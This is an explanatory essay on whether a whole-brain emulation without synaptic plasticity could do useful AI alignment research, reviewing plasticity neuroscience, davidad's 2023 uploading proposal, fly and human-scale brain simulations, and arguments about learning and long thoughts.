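# Could a whole-brain emulation that cannot learn still do useful thinking for AI safety?

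## What an emulation without synaptic plasticity would be

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's behaviour by simulating the internal processes that cause it, at some chosen level of detail. Nobody has made one of a human or a mouse. The idea interests people who worry about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because an emulated scientist could in principle run faster than a living one, and in as many copies as the hardware allows. But the methods proposed so far might reproduce a brain's electrical activity without its synaptic plasticity, the changes that this activity causes in the strength or existence of connections between neurons. Neuroscientists generally think these changes are the basis of lasting memory and skill.

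An emulation of a researcher's brain without synaptic plasticity would keep her mathematics, her English, her taste in problems and her memories of graduate school, because her brain's wiring already stored these when it was scanned. It could take in a question and think about it, but its synapses would not change, so it could not recall a new idea once that idea had dropped out of its current neural activity. A colleague who explained a new result to it on Monday would have to explain it again on Tuesday. Some people think such an emulation would be close to useless for research, while others think the skills it already had might be enough.

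### Neurons, synapses and emulation

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses. A pulse travels along a neuron's output fibre to a synapse, the junction with the next cell. *Theoretical models of synaptic short term plasticity* (Hennig, 2013) describes how the signal crosses the synapse. The pulse opens calcium channels in the ending of the sending cell, and the calcium concentration near the release site rises from about 30 nanomolar to between 10 and 30 micromolar. This makes small packets of a chemical, the neurotransmitter, far more likely to fuse with the cell's outer membrane and empty into the gap between the cells. The neurotransmitter binds to receptors on the receiving cell and changes its voltage. If enough synapses raise the voltage at about the same time, the receiving cell fires its own pulse.

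The strength of a synapse is the size of the voltage shift it produces for a given incoming signal. It depends on how many packets the sending cell has ready, how easily it releases them, and how many receptors the receiving cell has in place.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew the distinction between emulation and simulation that the field still uses. They describe a system by its state x, a rule f that turns the present state and the inputs I into the next state, and a rule g that turns the state into outputs O:

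x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), O(t) = g(x(t))

One system simulates another if, starting from a similar state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the other if its internal rule is also the same, up to a relabelling of the states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation of the diarist's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none.

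In this notation, a complete f would contain all of the brain's update rules, the rules by which activity changes neurons and synapses. A modeller can include the synaptic strengths in the state x, so that f changes them as the model runs, or write them into f as fixed numbers copied from the scan. A model with fixed strengths may still match the original's causal workings from one moment to the next, but it cannot learn in the way the original did.

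### How fast different parts of the brain change

Brains change on every timescale from milliseconds to years, and an emulation can include the fast changes while omitting the slow ones.

| Kind of change | How long it takes or lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Milliseconds | A pulse in the fastest fibres crosses the brain in about one millisecond |
| Short-term plasticity | Mostly milliseconds to seconds, sometimes minutes | A synapse weakens during rapid firing and recovers within seconds |
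| Long-term plasticity | Many minutes to years | A synapse gains receptors and stays stronger |
| Growth and pruning | Hours to months | New synaptic contacts form, and old ones disappear |

Short-term plasticity fades by itself. The simplest model that Hennig reviews treats the packets of neurotransmitter as a limited stock. Each pulse uses up a share p of the packets that are ready, and the stock refills with a time constant τ, typically of the order of seconds. If pulses arrive at a steady rate ν, the stock settles at a fraction 1/(1 + pντ) of its full level. If a synapse with p = 0.5 and τ = 1 second receives ten pulses a second, its response falls to about a sixth of what it was at rest. Three seconds after the pulses stop, the stock is back to about 96 per cent of its full level. Facilitation has the opposite effect, because calcium left over from earlier pulses makes release more likely.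 It usually fades within tens of milliseconds. Most synapses show a mixture of the two effects.

Long-term plasticity changes the physical structure of synapses. Its best-described forms are long-term potentiation, which strengthens synapses, and long-term depression, which weakens them. According to *How TRPC Channels Modulate Hippocampal Function*, at the synapses that carry most excitatory signals, potentiation adds AMPA receptors and enlarges the spine, the small protrusion on which the synapse sits. Depression removes receptors and shrinks the spine. Neuroscientists widely assume that such processes occur when a brain stores a memory.

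Over longer periods, the wiring itself changes. Sandberg and Bostrom cite studies in which spines in the adult brain changed within hours to days, although most stayed in place for months, and in which neurons extended or withdrew whole branches over months. A few regions of the adult brain also add new neurons, which takes more than a week. Some lasting changes happen outside synapses. *Biological function simulation in neuromorphic devices* describes "intrinsic plasticity", in which changes to a neuron's ion channels persistently alter its electrical properties. An emulation that could not learn at all would have to lack intrinsic plasticity too.

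The borders between these kinds are blurry. Reviews describe short-term plasticity as lasting up to several minutes, and long-term plasticity can begin within minutes, so their timescales meet at about the length of a sustained train of thought.

### The frozen emulation

In a frozen emulation, the wiring and long-term synaptic strengths stay as scanned while it runs. Neurons still fire and patterns of activity still change, so the emulation can respond to a question and hold the beginning of a sentence in mind until it reaches the end.

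An emulation that cannot learn could either include or omit short-term plasticity, and the two versions could behave quite differently. With short-term plasticity, synapses weaken with use and recover, as they do in a living brain, so each synapse's recent activity affects what it does next. Without it, the thousandth pulse in a burst has exactly the same effect on the receiving cell as the first. Hennig points out that short-term plasticity operates on the timescale of neural computation and behaviour, and so directly affects the computation that a circuit performs. Leaving it out could therefore distort thinking as it happens, as well as memory afterwards. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that including it would add one to three variables for each synapse, judged it "very likely" that a working emulation would need them, and expected only minor trouble in implementing them. Zanichelli and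 colleagues grade brain models by their plasticity. Emulations that cannot learn fall into the two lowest levels, which are completely static synapses and short-term plasticity alone. The higher levels add more extensive learning rules and then the full growth and pruning of connections.

Emulations without synaptic plasticity fit awkwardly into Sandberg and Bostrom's older ranking of success. The fourth level requires the full range of human behaviour and learning capacity. The fifth requires activity characteristic of one particular person, with most of that person's memories and skills. A frozen emulation of a researcher would fail the fourth level because it cannot learn, but it might still satisfy much of the fifth, since it could be recognisably her and know what she knew.

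How much the omission matters depends on how long the emulation runs. Sandberg and Bostrom think a modeller could probably ignore the growth of new neurons in an emulation meant to work faithfully for only a few days. The same reasoning suggests that missing long-term plasticity would do little harm in the first few seconds and more over minutes and hours, but it doesn't show when the emulation would stop thinking usefully.

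The researcher's emulation would also wake with a gap in its memory. Mapping a brain at the level of single synapses destroys it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe how technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image them. This preserves the brain's structure but not its activity. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore expect the emulation to lose the contents of working memory, the small amount of information a person keeps available for use over seconds to minutes, and to have amnesia for the time closest to the scan. They doubt that it would lose much more, because people have recovered their faculties and identity after near-drowning in cold water temporarily stopped their brain activity.

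Because the saved file never changes, the operators can start the emulation from the same state as often as they like. An episode is one run from that saved state until somebody stops or resets the emulation, and its length is the time the emulation experiences. At ten times human speed, a one-hour episode would take six minutes of real time.

### The 2023 proposal

Alignment research tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend, including systems that may become too capable for people to supervise directly. Many of those who want more of this research soon are afraid that companies will build such systems before anyone knows how to control them, and some think this could cause human extinction. They can try to slow down AI development or speed up alignment research.

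In 2023 the researcher David Dalrymple, who writes under the name davidad, gave a ten-minute talk on a plan for scanning and emulating human brains, which he thought might work before 2040 given unlimited funding. He then discussed the plan in a written dialogue, *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* (2023), with Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the organiser, who posted as jacobjacob. The organiser saw the plan as a way to speed up alignment research by uploading the researchers and running them faster, without making anyone better at the work. He compared this to OpenAI's plan at the time to build an automated alignment scientist. An upload was attractive because people might have better grounds for trusting something that began as a human being than for trusting a language model.

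The plan would start by soaking brain tissue in a gel that swells it elevenfold in each direction, so that light microscopes can resolve finer details. In the dialogue, davidad roughly estimated the microscopes' cost at $120 billion. A human central nervous system of about 1,400 cubic centimetres would swell to about 1.9 cubic metres. A suitable microscope images about 10,000 cubic micrometres a second, so finishing within ten years would take about 600,000 microscopes at $200,000 each. Imaging with X-rays from particle accelerators might cut the cost to $3 billion, but it can distinguish far fewer kinds of molecule.

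A scan captures a brain's structure, but researchers still need to turn that structure into a running model. To learn how, davidad wanted to use brain organoids, small clusters of human neurons grown in a dish. Researchers would record a living organoid's activity, then slice and scan it, and check whether a model built from the scan reproduced the recorded activity. A machine-learning team would work on the general problem of getting from scanned structure to equations that predict activity.

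All of this presupposes an answer to the question of what to scan. A brain contains a great deal besides neurons and their connections, including chemical marks on its DNA, networks of genes that regulate one another, and the protein tubes that form each cell's internal skeleton. What davidad called the standard argument for ignoring most of this material starts from the speed of human reactions:

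1. People perceive, decide and respond quickly.
2. A response passes through many neurons in turn, so each neuron must react faster still.
3. In so short a time, chemicals cannot diffuse far. They can cross the tiny gap at a synapse and little more.
4. Any fast signalling that does not happen at a synapse must therefore be electrical.
5. Electrical signalling needs a difference in voltage, and in brain tissue a voltage difference can exist only across a membrane.
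6. Therefore "all the cognitive information processing supervenes on the processes in the membranes and synapses".

"Supervenes", a term from philosophy, means here that two brains could not differ in their cognitive processing unless their membranes or synapses also differed. If that is right, a scan that captures the membranes and synapses well enough has captured everything that thinking depends on. Critics disputed whether an argument from quick reactions also covers thought that takes weeks.

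He warned against inferring from this conclusion, as people often do, that the shapes of the cells and the map of their connections would suffice. Membranes also contain many kinds of protein that receive, shape and send signals, and he expected at least dozens of these kinds to matter. On his account, much of what a person has learned, at least memories as opposed to skills, lies in the relative densities of receptors at synapses, so the scan would have to measure those densities too. Such a scan would record the results of past learning but not how synapses go on changing, because it captures each piece of tissue only once.

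This limitation appears near the end of the dialogue, in a list of questions the participants had not got round to. The organiser recalled hearing davidad say that an upload might resemble patient H.M. because the software had not "solved synaptic plasticity". H.M. could no longer form new lasting memories of facts and events after brain surgery in 1953. In the comments, davidad confirmed that uploads made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. That is a broader loss than H.M.'s, since his surgeon removed particular structures and left the synapses in the rest of his brain able to change.

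## Why brain simulations leave plasticity out, and what they can do without it

Uploads would be unable to learn largely because scanning destroys the tissue, so each synapse can be measured only once. To find out how a synapse changes with use, researchers would have to measure it, let the brain keep working for hours or days, and then measure it again.

Researchers can track changes in synapses only crudely in living brains. Two-photon microscopes, which use infrared lasers to see into live tissue, can follow some dendritic spines from one day to the next. But they reach only about a millimetre below the surface and resolve details of about a micrometre, while mapping the synapses in dense tissue requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres.

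A synapse's chemistry is harder to see than its shape because different receptor proteins look alike under an electron microscope. In expanded tissue, antibodies can tag four to six kinds of receptor in one imaging pass and up to about 20 over repeated rounds. A scan with enough rounds might record how strong each synapse was when the person died, but not how it would have changed afterward.

Even for small animals, modellers can rarely tell from existing recordings how a given stretch of brain activity changed the connections between neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to see single pulses. Recordings usually last minutes or hours, and very few datasets include both the activity and the wiring of the same animal.

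### Finding the update rules

To write the missing rules, modellers would need a great many facts of the form "a neuron of type X in state Y that receives inputs Z for a time T ends up in state W". Ordinary brain imaging is unlikely to supply these facts, because each measurement averages over thousands or millions of neurons, and many different rules could produce the same average. The remaining sources are laboratory experiments and molecular simulation.

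Researchers would turn stem cells into neurons of a known type and wait one to three months for them to mature. They would then stimulate the neurons in a set way, chemically fix them at a chosen moment, and measure their molecules under a microscope. Fixing kills the cells, so each measurement shows only their state at that moment. At roughly $30 to $100 each, a million measurements would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million would cost between $5 billion and $10 billion.

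Nobody knows how many measurements it would take to learn the rules by which neurons update. Researchers worked out the classic timing curve for one type of synapse from around a hundred recordings, and they have fitted detailed models of single signalling pathways to a few thousand measurements. But nobody has tried to learn the full update rules of even one type of neuron, and the human brain has between a hundred and a thousand types. A million measurements might be enough if researchers can study each type on its own, but even a hundred million might be too few if the rules depend heavily on the surrounding cells and chemicals. Neurons in a dish may also follow somewhat different rules from neurons in a living brain, where sleep, eating and anxiety could affect them.

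The alternative is to simulate a small part of a neuron molecule by molecule and derive the rules from the physics. This shows the whole course of a change instead of only its end, so one simulation might provide as much information as ten to a hundred physical measurements. But simulating ten seconds in a single spine, with about a thousand molecules from one signalling pathway, takes about ten days on one node of a supercomputer. Plasticity unfolds over minutes to hours and involves many more pathways. With present methods, simulation would probably cost ten to a thousand times as much as experiments for the same information. Better algorithms could reduce that cost, while experiments would remain slow because neurons in a dish take months to mature. Researchers would still need some experiments to check the simulated rules.

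Existing simpler formulas for plasticity reproduce how synapses change under particular laboratory stimulation, but whether they also hold for the irregular activity of a working brain is unknown. Sleep, stress, hormones, drugs and genetic differences all affect long-term learning through chains of enzymes, gene expression and the production of new proteins. A formula whose only input is the timing of electrical pulses cannot represent these effects.

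Researchers might have to work out the rules of plasticity only once. Most of the differences between people's brains probably lie in the wiring, so one good set of rules could serve many emulations, with some adjustment for each person's genes.

### The fruit fly model

In the meantime, modellers build brains with fixed synapses. The best-tested example is a model of the fruit fly that Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, made from a nearly complete wiring diagram of the adult fly's central brain. It has 127,400 neurons, and all of them obey the same equations:

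dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

g → g + w, each time a connected neuron fires

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input it has recently received. When a neighbour fires, g jumps by w, the strength of the connection between them, and then decays with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The input pushes the voltage up or down from its resting value of −52 millivolts, and without further input the voltage drifts back with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, resets, and stays unresponsive for 2.2 milliseconds.

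The modellers calculated the connection strengths from the scan. For each pair of neurons, they counted the synapses, made the total positive if the sending neuron probably excites others or negative if it probably inhibits them, and multiplied it by a single constant, the model's only free parameter. Nothing in the equations changes these strengths (w), so the model has neither long-term nor short-term plasticity.

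Most of the tests concerned feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. The modellers made the simulated sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, and MN9 fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only one run out of 100, so the model's success depended on the fly's actual wiring.

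Shiu and colleagues then compared the model with living flies, genetically modified so that light would switch on chosen neurons. The model predicted that 11 of 106 cell types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 that it predicted would have no effect, four did have one. The model also predicted that one group of taste neurons, which researchers had thought attracted flies to food, would suppress feeding unless the sugar was very strong. Experiments on real flies confirmed both the suppression and the exception for strong sugar. The model also identified the main neurons that make a fly groom its antennae.

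Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could check, 91 per cent agreed with experiment. This figure is somewhat inflated, because most of the cell types in the 106-type comparison have no effect on the proboscis. Answering "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106, or 87 per cent, compared with the model's 95 per cent. On the remaining predictions, the model was right 84 per cent of the time, which is still impressive for a model with one adjustable number.

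Its failures had fairly clear causes. Every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it, so switching on an inhibitory neuron has no effect when there is no activity to suppress. The model also omits the slower chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave, which is probably why it got at least one cell type wrong. None of these errors obviously comes from the lack of plasticity, but the tests didn't require plasticity, since they covered only what a fly's brain does in the moments after a taste or a touch. Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the virtual fly does no flying, socialising, singing or learning.

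### The "uploaded" fly

*We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) claimed much more for the same model. Andregg, chief executive of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, announced in March 2026 that his team had connected it to a simulated body in a virtual world, where it walked, groomed and fed. He said the fly had "91% behavior accuracy", but that figure appears to come from the 2024 paper, which tested predictions about particular neurons and reflexes, not the behaviour of the virtual fly. He acknowledged that the model had no plasticity rules and that the fly could not form long-term memories.

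Critics objected mainly that little of the behaviour came from the simulated brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains that the brain model runs for 15 milliseconds at a time, after which software converts the activity of a few hand-picked neurons into commands such as "walk forward" or "groom". Controllers that other researchers had already trained for the virtual body then move the legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do that work, and the demonstration included none of them. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, feed when touching sugar and otherwise walk would have produced much the same video. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* makes the stronger claim that such a body could turn even the output of a random generator into something that looked like a fly.

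The foundation, which promotes brain emulation, also asks whether the model carries an individual's memories. That question is more relevant to the emulated researcher, who would be useful only because of what she knew. The model's wiring came from a particular fly, but the number of synapses between two neurons only roughly indicates the strength of their connection. Neither the 2024 tests nor the demonstration checked whether the model had kept anything that the fly had learned.

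### Worms, mice and human-sized networks

The nematode worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram for nearly four decades. BAAIWorm, probably the most advanced model of a whole animal, reproduces its basic movements. *From small brains to smart machines* describes how, in this kind of model, simulated neurons drive simulated muscle fibres, which bend a soft body, and the body's movement through its surroundings changes what the neurons sense next. The simulated nervous system therefore does more to produce movement than it did in Eon's fly. But BAAIWorm's synapses are also fixed, so it cannot learn, and it doesn't represent any particular worm.

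Simulations of mammalian brains have grown much larger, but they are still not copies of any individual's brain. The 2025 simulation of the whole mouse cortex by Kuriyama and colleagues has 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, but it could not have used a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain because none exists yet.

The largest human-scale simulation is CerebroSim, which runs on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. In *CerebroSim*, Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, about as many of each as a human brain has. They leave out plasticity because, they write, "the biological evidence remains insufficient" to set its parameters reliably across a whole brain.

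CerebroSim is further from an emulation than its number of synapses suggests. The modellers used magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) measurements of the grey matter in each small block of brain to divide the neurons among the blocks in proportion. A second kind of MRI, which tracks the movement of water along nerve fibres, gave the probability that neurons in one block connect to neurons in another. The modellers then chose the individual connections at random and drew their strengths and delays from bell curves. The cortex has 16 billion neurons in 18,432 blocks, an average of nearly 900,000 per block. What a person has learned depends on details much smaller than a block, which CerebroSim fills in at random.

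The program doesn't store most of its synapses. When a neuron fires, it can recreate that neuron's connections from a saved random seed, use them, and discard them. In a test on just under 1 per cent of the brain, this and a more compact index cut memory use to about 22 per cent of the original. The method works only because the synapses are random and never change. If they came from a real scan, or if learning could change them, the computer would have to store each one separately.

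Feng and colleagues tested whether the program ran efficiently and whether its neurons fired in plausible patterns. They show activity from 5,638 neurons in a region that processes touch, once with settings meant to imitate epilepsy and once with normal ones. The model has no task or behaviour that anyone could compare with a person's.

An earlier model of similar size was based on a real person's brain, but the scan was so coarse that there is no reason to expect the model to know anything that person knew. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons with wiring extrapolated from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. Schons reports that the simulation ran at 1/120th of real speed for about five minutes of brain time, with an average of 600 synapses per neuron, five to ten times too few.

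The huge simulations are weaker evidence about frozen emulations than the fly simulation, because they show only that computers can update a human-sized network. The fly simulation shows that a real wiring diagram with fixed connection strengths can reproduce some of what a brain does, but only for quick reactions that the animal mostly did not have to learn. No experiment has yet tested whether a skill learned in life survives scanning and still works in a frozen model.

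### Whether a frozen model counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues define a "minimal brain emulation" by the features a model must have to count as an emulation at all, regardless of how accurate its output is. In their table, the plasticity requirement is the highest of the four levels described earlier, full dynamic plasticity. A frozen model is at least two levels short of this, and adding one of the standard learning rules would still leave it one level short.

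The same table has scales for what a model can do. If a frozen emulation of a researcher worked as its supporters hope, it might score at the top for complex behaviour and personality, but it would score at or near the bottom for learning, on a scale that runs from none through seconds and days to years.

The Carboncopies Foundation defines emulation less strictly. It requires only that an emulation reproduce the relevant behaviours in the same way the original does, and says that which behaviours are relevant depends on the purpose. On this definition, a frozen model could count as an emulation for answering a question in ten minutes but not for spending a year on a research programme.

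The stricter definition does protect the basis for trusting an emulation in a new situation, which is that it behaves as the original did for the same underlying reasons. If long-term plasticity affects how a person thinks over an hour, a frozen copy will no longer have quite the same reasons by the end of that hour, and ten-second tests would not reveal the difference.

### Adding approximate rules

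An obvious response is to give the emulation some plausible learning rule and accept that it will be slightly wrong. The extra computing would be affordable, since it might only double the memory and processing needed. The best-known candidate is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which the change in a synapse depends on the order in which its two neurons fire. If Δt is the time from the sending neuron's pulse to the receiving neuron's pulse, a common version is:

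Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if the sender fires first (Δt > 0)

Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if the receiver fires first (Δt < 0)

A synapse gets stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving neuron, and so may have helped to make it fire, and weaker when the sending neuron fires just after. A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible changes, and the two time constants set how quickly the effect fades as the gap between their pulses grows. With a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds gives about 61 per cent of the largest change, and a gap of 60 milliseconds gives about 5 per cent.

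This rule is unstable on its own, because a stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire just after the sender, which strengthens the synapse again. Living brains have slower processes that hold such growth in check, and a modeller would have to get the balance between them right. If an error in the balance made synapses grow by only 0.01 per cent per second, they would be 0.6 per cent too strong after a minute, which probably nobody would notice. They would be 43 per cent too strong after an hour and, if nothing stopped them, more than 5,000 times their correct strength after a day. The modeller could impose a maximum strength, but many synapses would then reach it, and the differences among them would disappear.

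The scan was meant to capture those differences because they hold the emulated researcher's mathematics and memories. A bad learning rule would gradually overwrite them. A frozen emulation forgets what happened this morning, but its synapses keep everything they held at the scan. This is the main reason slightly wrong learning rules might do more harm than having no rules at all.

People disagree about how much error a brain can tolerate. In the comments on *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one reader argued that imperfect uploads might work because artificial neural networks keep working after engineers prune them, round off their weights or add noise. Another replied that this kind of damage is mostly independent from one connection to the next, so the errors can cancel out. But an error shared by the whole model can push everything in the same direction, as a tiny dose of LSD does.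 A wrong update rule seems closer to a shared error, because it repeatedly applies the same mistake at every synapse it governs.

Medicine offers some evidence that people are sensitive to such changes. Benzodiazepines impair memory formation, some antidepressants alter emotional reactions, and a difference of one amino acid in an enzyme called COMT measurably affects how people think. Yet many people who lose a good deal of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak. This suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would remain coherent but might drift from the original, like someone who has taken a drug for a long time. The comparison is imperfect because these drugs also affect the fast signals between neurons, so their effects don't all come from altered learning.

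Operators could limit the damage by resetting the emulation to its saved file. If they did so after ten minutes, the error above would have made synapses only 6 per cent too strong. But resetting also erases whatever the emulation has learned, so it protects least in long episodes, which are the reason to want learning rules. Testing the rules would also be difficult. Operators could compare an emulation's quick reactions with recordings made before the scan, but they could not check whether it learned over a month as the original would have, because the scan killed the original. They would have to rely on animals and on scans of other people.

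### Learning inside neurons

Even perfect rules for how synapses change might not account for all learning. *C. elegans* learns which temperatures to seek or avoid, and part of this learning happens inside a neuron. Experience adjusts the neuron's internal signalling, which resets the temperature at which the neuron responds least. This adjustment requires new proteins and takes several hours. A similar internal change shifts the balance between attraction and repulsion. A map of the worm's synapses would not show either change.

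This is evidence that learning doesn't always mean changing connections, but it is unclear how far it applies to people. A worm with 300 neurons may need each one to serve several functions, while a human brain with 86 billion can spread a memory over many connections. Human neurons do change their electrical properties with experience (intrinsic plasticity), but nobody knows how much of a mathematician's skill depends on such changes.

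What a frozen emulation loses depends on what the scan measures. If davidad is right that fast thinking depends only on membranes and synapses, a change inside a neuron can affect a quick thought only by altering something at the membrane, such as the number of ion channels. A scan that counted the channels would preserve that effect, and the emulation would lose only the ability to change it further. If the scan recorded only connections and their strengths, the emulation would also start with some of the person's learned skills damaged.

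## The case that an emulation must be able to learn

Suppose the scan captures all of a researcher's skills, and her emulation lacks only the ability to change them. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who would rather increase people's intelligence genetically than emulate their brains, doubted that this would be enough. In the comments on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?*, he wrote that most of the thinking people care about takes more than five minutes, not three seconds, and might depend on non-electrical changes in the brain, such as synaptic plasticity. If it does, a model of the electrical circuits could perform tasks already "compiled into low-level code", but not tasks that require thinking.

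The phrase comes from programming, where a compiler translates a program into instructions that a machine can carry out directly. A compiled skill is an ability that someone learned before the scan and can use without further lasting change in the brain. Benson-Tilsen wanted to know whether davidad believed that thinking never needs lasting change, or that some thinking doesn't need it and this part would be enough to greatly reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

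### The gap in the reaction-time argument

On this objection, the first five steps of davidad's argument are true, but the sixth does not follow from them. People do react quickly, chemicals do diffuse slowly, and voltage differences do need membranes. But the premises are about quick reactions, so they support a conclusion only about the processing in quick reactions, not about "all the cognitive information processing". To reach that conclusion, davidad would also need the premise that a long thought is a chain of quick ones and that nothing slower carries information from one link to the next.

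The gap is easier to see if the brain's state is split into its activity, a, and its long-term synaptic strengths, w:

a(t+1) = f(I, a(t), w(t))

w(t+1) = w(t) + h(a(t), w(t))

Here I is the input, f governs the fast activity, and h is the brain's learning rule. A frozen emulation sets h to zero. Over three seconds the learning rule usually changes w very little, so the emulation and the brain should behave alike. But a five-minute thought contains a hundred three-second stretches, and a four-hour afternoon contains 4,800. If later stretches depend on how earlier ones changed w, the emulation's behavior will increasingly differ from the brain's. Reaction times can't be used to estimate how soon this would happen, because they are evidence about f, not h.

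Davidad's conclusion, as he worded it, could still be true, because the results of learning are differences in membranes and synapses. But his argument was about what to scan. It doesn't show how long an emulation made from the scan could keep thinking, because the chemistry that changes synapses works inside the cell over minutes and hours.

One participant in the dialogue tried to extend the argument by proposing to ignore any process slower than human thought. Another replied that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, influence both synapses and how fast neurons conduct signals. davidad put the chance that glia would block the project at roughly 30 per cent, and thought it very plausible that getting a working mind would require some understanding of them.

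Benson-Tilsen had raised the question in 2023, but in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) he states flatly that the thinking people care about needs the slow processes in neurons, meaning those that take more than five seconds. He adds that nobody knows much about these processes, and that most people working on emulation leave them alone because they have enough other problems. He gives no evidence that the slow processes are necessary. His threshold has also changed. In 2023 he used five minutes, as the length of a thought, whereas five seconds is the length of a process inside a cell. Some short-term plasticity lasts longer than five seconds, so a frozen emulation that included it would have some of the slow processes he says it needs.

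### The purple tree and the string theorist

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies the brain's algorithms for AI safety, agreed with the 2023 objection but conceded more to the other side. He wrote that people can do a lot without changing their synapses. Someone asked to imagine an upside-down purple tree can immediately answer questions about it, even though she has never thought about such a tree before, because her brain can combine what it already stores in new ways. A frozen emulation could therefore do more than repeat routines that its original had rehearsed.

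Byrnes thinks an emulation that cannot learn would be unable to get good at a subject its original didn't know before the scan. People do this over weeks and months, and he thinks lasting changes to synapses are central to the process. His example is Edward Witten, a leading string theorist. An emulation of Witten without this plasticity would know far more string theory than the AI models of 2023 did. But Byrnes says it could not write groundbreaking papers as Witten can, because it could not "build new knowledge on top of new knowledge".

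On the day of the scan, the emulation could presumably do whatever Witten could do that day. It could find the mistake in a colleague's draft, and it might even finish a breakthrough he had nearly reached. The next breakthrough would be harder, because the real Witten could work with the first result for weeks, until he could use it without effort and see what it failed to explain. The emulation would have to read about that result as if for the first time. Suppose each new idea takes an hour to grasp, and the emulation can somehow retain ideas for an eight-hour run. In a subject where each idea depends on the one before, it would never get past the eighth, however many times it was run.

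Byrnes gave no evidence for his conclusion beyond the example. The conclusion is plausible for a subject like string theory, where ideas build on one another, but less plausible for work that consists of many separate problems.

### Long thoughts and intellectual growth

Two claims are easy to confuse here. The long-thought claim is that people need long-term plasticity during a single stretch of thinking that lasts minutes or hours. The growth claim is that they need it to become better at something over weeks or months. If the long-thought claim is true, a frozen emulation could not get through an afternoon's work, even on a familiar kind of problem. If only the growth claim is true, it could get through the afternoon but would be no more expert after a hundred afternoons than after one.

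Benson-Tilsen raised the long-thought claim as a possibility in a comment. Byrnes at first seemed to assert both that claim and the growth claim, since the human abilities he had in mind unfold over "minutes and hours and days and weeks". But when another commenter asked whether a frozen emulation could take a mathematics olympiad, he said he had no strong opinion. So he asserts the growth claim and is undecided about the long-thought claim.

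The length of a task doesn't settle either claim. A computer can run the same unchanged program for a month because it keeps its intermediate results in memory. A person can drive for five hours using only the skills she had when she set out. A long thought does need some way to carry earlier results forward, but long-term plasticity is only one candidate. Continuing neural activity, short-term plasticity or notes on paper might also do it.

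Some chemical changes also last for hours but aren't permanent. An animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later may avoid that food from then on. Two chemical changes in the insular cortex, a region involved in taste, seem to make this possible. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the new taste. One wears off after about three hours and the other after about eight, so the brain still has a trace of the taste when the sickness starts. Something similar might explain why an idea from this morning comes to mind more easily than one from last week. If so, a frozen emulation without such changes might think less well by late afternoon, even if the afternoon's work required no permanent memories. Benson-Tilsen would then be right to worry about non-electrical changes, but this wouldn't show that long thoughts need long-term plasticity.

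Byrnes has since moved further from the long-thought claim. In 2026 a commenter pointed out that AI models were imitating eight hours of expert programming, which seems to involve some learning, such as finding one's way around unfamiliar code. Byrnes answered that an ordinary person would have to learn, but that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do such tasks without learning anything new. Reading that much would take a century, day and night. On this view, the need to learn depends on how much of the task is new to the person doing it, and the task's length is only a rough guide to that. No living researcher has read nearly that much, so she would run into unfamiliar ideas sooner than such a reader would.

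Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless people stop building it. In the comments on the 2023 dialogue, davidad reported that Yudkowsky had said uploads are useless for reducing this risk if they cannot learn. This is the harshest verdict on frozen emulations, but the report is second-hand and includes no reasons, so Yudkowsky could have had either claim in mind. davidad said he had no strong view of his own.

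### Why notes might not be enough

An emulation that cannot learn could still write notes, but Byrnes doubts that notes can replace learning. He argues this most fully in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), an essay about language models. A model's connection strengths, or weights, normally stay fixed while people use it, so developers try to compensate by giving it more text to work from or files in which to keep notes. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats continual learning as a matter of managing this text. Byrnes argues that this solves the wrong problem, because a learner needs new ways of understanding information as well as a record of it. He thinks no system of notes could give a 15-year-old what she would gain from 20 years of becoming an expert.

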